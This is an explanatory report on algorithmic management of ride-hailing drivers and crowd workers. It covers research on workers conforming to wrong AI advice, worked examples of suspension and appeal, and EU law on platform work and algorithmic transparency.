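Still, workers who don't feel controlled may not be in control. Rye and Oppegaard (2023), in *Platformization as subsumption*, describe Oslo drivers who had considerable autonomy over when and how they worked but much less over the terms. The platforms determined how many rides they got, what they earned and whether they could stay.

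Their contentment also depended on what they compared the job with. In *A step up?* (Oppegaard, 2024), drivers saw taxi work as one of very few jobs open to them in Norway, and as a better one. They liked having no direct supervisor but were frustrated by their long hours. They could leave any single platform fairly easily, but leaving taxi driving would have been harder.

### Following advice that is plainly wrong

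Zalmanson's later work with Yotam Liel offers a reason for compliance that has little to do with money or alternatives. They studied algorithmic conformity, in which people follow an algorithm's recommendation even though they could see without help that it is wrong.

In *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, Liel and Zalmanson (2020) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where workers do short online tasks for small payments. The participants made simple visual judgments and were given misleading advice that appeared to come from an AI. The design resembles Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people matched the lengths of lines after several others in the room had confidently given the same wrong answer. Many went along with the group at least some of the time.

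*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025), the final version of the research, reports four studies in which 1,445 crowd workers classified simple images and substantial percentages followed wrong advice. It is important to the design that the task was easy. Someone who accepts a computer's wrong answer to a hard question may reasonably have thought that the computer knew better, but that explanation is much weaker if she can do the task perfectly by herself.

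The clearest figures come from *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), which covered three studies with 1,085 people. Workers followed the wrong recommendation in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, depending on the study and condition, so in most tasks they relied on their own judgment. Because these are shares of tasks, a figure of 25% could mean that a quarter of the workers always gave in or that every worker gave in a quarter of the time, and the two would call for different remedies.

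Workers followed an algorithm's recommendation more often than an identical one from humans, so seeing a wrong answer can't by itself explain why they conformed. They also conformed less when they thought their decisions would have a large real-world effect.

Liel and Zalmanson propose that people feel social pressure to agree. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people follow others who they think know better, from normative influence, where people follow others because disagreeing is uncomfortable. Normative influence usually comes from other people, but Liel and Zalmanson think an algorithm can exert it too if the workplace treats the algorithm as a legitimate authority. They asked participants how uncomfortable they felt disagreeing with the AI, and this discomfort statistically accounted for part of the conformity.

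Other causes may also contribute to conformity, such as a wish to save effort. People who earn a little for each task have a reason to click on the suggested answer and move on. They might take more care when a decision seems important, which would also produce the result about real-life impact. The comparison with human advice is harder to explain this way, though workers might think an algorithm's suggestion is a safer shortcut. The link between discomfort and conformity is also a correlation. The experimenters could assign people to see AI advice but not to feel uncomfortable, so another trait, such as a general wish to please, might cause both.

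Workers may also comply to protect their pay. On Mechanical Turk, the person who posts a task can reject the work and refuse to pay for it. A worker who sees an AI's answer on the screen may suspect that the client wants that answer. Agreeing would then be prudent, even if she knew the answer was wrong. This explanation is close to what Liel and Zalmanson mean by legitimacy within a work setting, but it depends more on fear of losing pay than on embarrassment.

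### Why would drivers resist what crowd workers accept?

A driver who hunts for loopholes and a crowd worker who won't contradict a picture's wrong label seem to have opposite attitudes to software, but differences in their situations could explain much of the contrast.

The most obvious difference between the driver and the crowd worker is what each stands to lose. A driver who obeys a bad instruction may spend half an hour earning almost nothing, while the crowd worker loses little by agreeing. People in the experiments conformed less when the stakes seemed higher, which fits this explanation. But those stakes were the decision's effects in the world, and a driver's own income may well be a stronger motive.

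The tasks also differ. An image has a correct label that the worker and the client presumably both want, whereas a ride request has no correct answer, because it can be a sensible match for Uber and a bad job for the driver. When she refuses it, she is protecting her interests rather than correcting a mistake. She could be quick to refuse bad rides and still follow the app's navigation down a road she knows is blocked.

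Experience probably matters as well, because it teaches people what happens when they say no. A driver who has completed a few thousand trips has learned this, but a crowd worker using an AI adviser for the first time has not. The crowd workers could already spot errors without that experience.

Drivers also compare screenshots and tell newcomers which rules they can ignore, whereas a participant in an online experiment considers the recommendation alone. Asch found that people conformed much less when just one other person in the room gave the right answer, and driver forums may similarly make drivers less likely to comply.

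These explanations are guesses, because none of the studies compares the two groups directly. The drivers were volunteers talking about their own work over months or years, while the crowd workers were new to a task designed to mislead them. For a direct comparison, researchers could give working drivers plainly bad advice in their own app, and vary whether following it cost them money and whether they could first ask another driver.

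## What would make management by algorithm transparent and fair?

Zalmanson has written much more about what goes wrong when software manages people than about how to fix it. His clearest statement on transparency is in a 2017 University of Warwick press release, where he said that drivers "do not know how decisions are made or even how jobs are allocated". He linked their resentment to this and to having only an email address to turn to when something went wrong. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other. A driver who knows why Uber suspended her may still have nobody who can reverse the suspension, and even if she reaches a helpful person, that person may have no idea why the software did it.

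Zalmanson told The Innovator that many companies expect AI supervision to be fairer, more consistent and more efficient than human supervision, and that "to some extent, they're right". A human supervisor may go easy on a friend, while software applies the same threshold to everyone. But a consistently applied rule can still be unfair if it ignores why someone broke it. AIMLAB's *When There's No Boss, There's the System*, a short summary from his lab, lists consistent evaluation as an advantage of algorithmic management and limited human context as a drawback.

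Workers' own sense of fairness is not a reliable guide to whether an algorithm treats them fairly. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) cites research in which productivity rose under AI management when workers valued its impartiality, particularly if they expected a human manager to be biased. But in the paper's own experiment, workers with an AI manager accepted lower pay and stayed just as motivated. People who assume that software is impartial may put up with a wage they would have resented from a human boss.

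### The support desk becomes the manager

Zalmanson's most original point here is about technical support. With no supervisor to turn to, drivers bring support staff the problems they would otherwise take to a manager. The staff interpret the software's decisions and occasionally override them, and Zalmanson told The Innovator that this makes them "brokers of algorithmic authority". But companies created these jobs to fix bugs, and most support staff have no training in conflict resolution, empathy or crisis management. He says companies are starting to realise that they can't fill the posts with part-time students and need mature, full-time professionals who can deal with distressed workers.

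Training would not be enough, though. Even a kind, well-trained agent can't explain anything if they see only the message the driver has already seen, and can only apologise if they can't change the record. *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in March 2026, recommends that companies disclose how much authority their review teams have and what training the reviewers received. The proposal is not Zalmanson's, but it fits his diagnosis well.

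Zalmanson advises companies to settle who is accountable for decisions made by AI, by people or by both. His example is a ride-sharing fleet that tells drivers to rely on AI for navigation and dispatch, although the AI is wrong 10% of the time. If a driver gets 20 instructions in a shift, about two will be wrong, with nothing to show which. She can follow all 20, including the bad ones, or override some on a hunch and perhaps reject good ones. Clear accountability could stop the company from blaming her whichever she chose, though it wouldn't help her spot the errors.

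Managers also worry about algorithmic management. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries. The problem they reported most often was unclear accountability after a wrong decision. Fewer reported being unable to follow the software's logic.

### Why don't more workers complain?

An appeal process helps only the people who use it. Hadar, Liel, Zalmanson, Gal Oestreicher-Singer and colleagues studied 831 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Speaking Up in Online Labor Platforms*. About 75% regularly faced unfair treatment, yet most did not speak up.

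The figure may not hold for drivers, whose work is very different. But it suggests that platforms should be careful about taking a low number of complaints as a sign that workers are treated fairly. If 75 of 100 workers are treated unfairly and one in five of them complains, the platform receives 15 complaints and may conclude that the other 85 workers are content.

AIMLAB attributes part of the problem to platforms that give workers no proper channel for their concerns. In *To Speak up or Shut up?*, a separate study of crowd workers, Deng, Taylor and Joshi (2023) found six influences on whether workers spoke up: a sense of duty, a judgement about whether speaking up would help, identification with other workers, anger or frustration, a feeling of futility, and a wish to achieve. Workers took their concerns to other workers, to the client who had posted the job or to the platform.

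Two of those influences, workers' judgement of whether speaking up would work and their feeling of futility, depend on whether anyone is likely to act. People will probably stop filling in a complaints form if it never changes a decision. Martin Adam, who co-wrote the 2026 study of Uber drivers, told the University of Göttingen that platforms should explain changes to their systems and create "genuine opportunities for feedback and escalation". He thinks companies would benefit too, because complaints can reveal bad rules and design flaws.

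### A driver suspended for declining trips

Maya, an invented driver, works for a platform that suspends drivers for three days if they accept fewer than 80% of their last 50 requests. She has accepted 38, or 76%, so the app locks her out. She usually earns €100 a day and will lose about €300. The platform sent the first four of the 12 requests she did not accept while her phone had no signal in an underground car park, and it recorded them as refusals because it treats any unanswered request as declined. She turned down the other eight because the passengers were far away and the fares were low.

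Notice would have given Maya a chance to avoid the suspension. With a warning after the ninth missed request, she would have known that she could miss only one more. She had knowingly declined only five, so the warning might also have prompted her to ask about the other four. But she might simply have accepted the next few long pick-ups and kept her account by doing the badly paid trips she wanted to avoid.

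An explanation lets her check the decision afterwards. She could find the car-park error in minutes from a list of the 12 requests, with their times and the 80% rule, but not from a message saying she had "breached our terms". Even then, she couldn't unlock the account herself.

That requires a human reviewer with the power to overrule the software. Without the four false refusals, Maya has accepted 38 of 46 requests, or about 83%, so the reviewer should let her back on. A review that takes four days comes too late to do anything except perhaps compensate her. But if her signal had been fine and she had declined all 12 requests on purpose, an honest reviewer would uphold the suspension. The software would have applied the rule correctly, so Maya's disagreement would be with the rule itself.

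Bargaining could change the rule itself. Drivers' representatives might persuade the platform to stop counting refusals of distant pick-ups. Maya's acceptance rate would then be 90% (38 of 42 requests), even with the car-park error. They might instead persuade it to pay drivers for the journey to the passenger, which is probably better because somebody still has to collect passengers who live far out. Either change would take months to negotiate, so neither would help Maya this week.

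Maya is at least lucky that the platform suspended her openly. If it had just sent her fewer requests, she would have had no single decision to appeal. Qinlei Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes this problem on freelance sites such as Upwork, where a worker's invitations can gradually stop because of the ranking software, falling demand or clients' preferences. Wang suggests keeping records that link changes in a worker's ranking to dates, job categories and the work available at the time. A reviewer could then tell whether the software or the market caused the decline.

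### Would drivers game rules they could see?

The main objection to publishing rules like Maya's is that drivers will exploit them. If Uber's help pages had included the detail that gave one driver unlimited use of the destination filter, thousands of others might have copied him. Wang explains that the EU's Platform to Business Regulation already requires platforms to disclose the main factors in their rankings but lets them withhold details that would help people game the system.

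How much the objection matters depends on why drivers work around the app. Some are confused, like the driver who turned down a distant request because three other drivers were closer to the passenger. If those drivers were about to finish trips of their own, a line on the screen explaining this might have been enough. Uber could also have answered the suspicion that it withheld rides from drivers close to a bonus, if the suspicion was false. If it was true, an honest explanation would have made drivers angrier, with good reason.

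The drivers at Reagan National Airport were unhappy with their pay, not confused. A clearer explanation of surge pricing would not have resolved their complaint, and might have helped them better time when they switched off the app. To remove their motive, Uber would have had to change what it paid.

These effects could offset each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that drivers in a city work around the app 100 times a week, 40 times out of confusion and 60 times over pay. Publishing the rules halves the cases caused by confusion, which removes 20. If it also makes workarounds over pay 25% more common, that adds 15, and the total falls to 95. If it makes them 50% more common, that adds 30, and the total rises to 110. The Uber research measured neither effect, but a platform could measure both by explaining a rule in some cities and not in others.

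Secrecy did not stop drivers from gaming Uber's app, and it favours those with good contacts. A driver who learns the tricks in private groups can take advantage of the system, while a newcomer has to accept it as it is.

A sensible test for publishing a rule is whether the easiest way to satisfy it is to do what it is meant to encourage. Maya's 80% rule mostly passes, because drivers who know it will accept more trips. The platform would also need a rule about accepting trips and then cancelling them. The exact threshold that triggers a fraud check fails the test, because drivers would mainly use that number to stay just below it.

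Privacy International proposes a public register of every algorithm used to manage workers, which would show how much each input matters. A company could give exact weights or just rate each input as high, medium or low. The group also thinks collective agreements should give workers access to information about the algorithms, confidentially if necessary. Representatives could then check the details that a company has good reason not to publish.

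Explaining individual decisions will still reveal some of those details. If a platform tells every suspended driver exactly what she did wrong, drivers who compare messages on a forum will soon work out the thresholds. That is probably better than taking away people's income without telling them why.

### What EU law offers drivers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, would give Maya much of what she needs. According to Wang, Article 9 requires platforms to be open about their automated decisions, including restrictions on who gets work, while Articles 10 and 11 provide for human oversight, explanations and reviews. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can contest decisions that affect their conditions and that the directive supports their representatives' rights to information and consultation.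 None of these rights alone would stop a platform from keeping an 80% rule.

Article 11 of the directive also excludes self-employed people who count as business users under the Platform to Business Regulation, which has its own complaint procedures. Zalmanson's criticism that Uber combines an employee's supervision with a freelancer's costs is relevant here too, because a worker's legal status affects how she can appeal.

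Most drivers can't yet rely on the new rules. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write them into national law. The next day, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four had missed the deadline. The four that met it were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Haász adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and that about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

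Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) point out in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that the late countries risk fines. That does little to help a suspended driver, because a directive is addressed to governments and she generally can't enforce it directly against a private company.

### From platforms to ordinary workplaces

Zalmanson's newer research is about workplaces that the directive does not cover. The European Research Council is funding a project called AlgoHumanBoss, which asks what happens when an algorithm works beside a human boss instead of replacing one. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, sets out four parts:

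- Researchers will observe workers and supervisors at five organisations in different industries and develop a theory of how their relationships change.
- They will interview a large sample of managers who have introduced algorithmic management.
- Workers will face simulated dilemmas in virtual reality, in which a person and an algorithm give them conflicting directions.
- The researchers will work with organisations to find ways of reducing the harm.

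These are still plans. The third part could reveal a good deal about accountability, because Uber drivers had no human boss to contradict the app. The fourth is the most likely to produce the practical advice that Zalmanson's work has mostly lacked.

He has also followed a leading technology company for two years as it adopted AI. AIMLAB lists a May 2026 podcast about the study, titled "From the Wild West to a Much Larger Management Layer". The title seems to contradict his prediction in The Innovator that there would be fewer middle managers, perhaps with one person overseeing hundreds of workers. The two would be consistent if the larger layer consists of ordinary employees, since he also said that every worker is becoming a manager of AI assistants. But the title isn't evidence of what the study found, and the lab's announcement mentions trust, productivity and collaboration only as topics,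 without giving results.

*Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) examines a case from a conventional workplace where managers had not set out to build a surveillance system. The software still concentrated knowledge among fewer people and left workers with less power. If that is typical, managers' good intentions won't protect workers, who need some say while the company is still designing the system.

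Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that EU law does not adequately protect such workers. The AI Act misses tools that fall outside its definition of AI, and a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. They want the planned Quality Jobs Act to give workers in every sector the right to know which systems are in use and what criteria they apply, along with independent human review. Employers would remain responsible for software they buy from vendors. This answers the question of accountability more definitely than Zalmanson has.

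The Quality Jobs Act does not exist yet. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) listed algorithmic management among five priority areas in July, but Pape's European Parliament briefing, *Towards a quality jobs act* (2026), cautioned that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five. On 7 December, Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported that the Commission was due to publish its proposal on 15 December and that unions wanted it reworked. The European Parliament and national governments would have to agree on a text before the act could bind any employer.

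### Consultation or bargaining?

The best evidence that consulting workers can improve these systems comes from a small OECD laboratory experiment. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes how workers, managers and works council members from three German manufacturing firms discussed how a simulated algorithmic management system should work. Works councils are the elected bodies that represent staff in German firms. Changes to the simulated system could affect both productivity and job quality, and the participants agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and make the job better.

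The experiment recorded what participants judged the design would do, and nobody had to work under it afterwards. Aloisi and De Stefano therefore overstate the result a little when they summarise it as showing that consultation preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. Milanez calls for further research with more participants, sectors and countries. German works councils also have legal rights over workplace technology, so the participants had more power, and more practice at this kind of discussion, than most Uber drivers.

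The experiment also provides little evidence about disputes where one side's gain is the other's loss. A factory can often find a design that is both faster and less stressful. Splitting a £20 fare is harder, because each extra pound for the driver is a pound less for Uber unless the passenger pays more.

Outside the laboratory, consultation often doesn't reach the people whom the software manages. In the OECD's survey of managers, 63% of firms said they consulted workers, but according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, they mainly consulted other managers. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also cites evidence from Nordic countries that the harms are milder where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining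 over whether and how a company introduces a system, because workers who hear about the system shortly before it is installed have no real influence.

Littler, a law firm that represents employers, calls the Platform Work Directive's duty to consult worker representatives about algorithms "onerous" and notes that systems of representation differ widely between countries. Representation is a serious problem in ride-hailing, because drivers work alone, many for several companies at once, and a platform that wants to consult them may find that nobody has the authority to speak for them. Until drivers have representatives, the right to consultation will be much less useful to them than the right to an explanation or a review, which each driver can use on her own.
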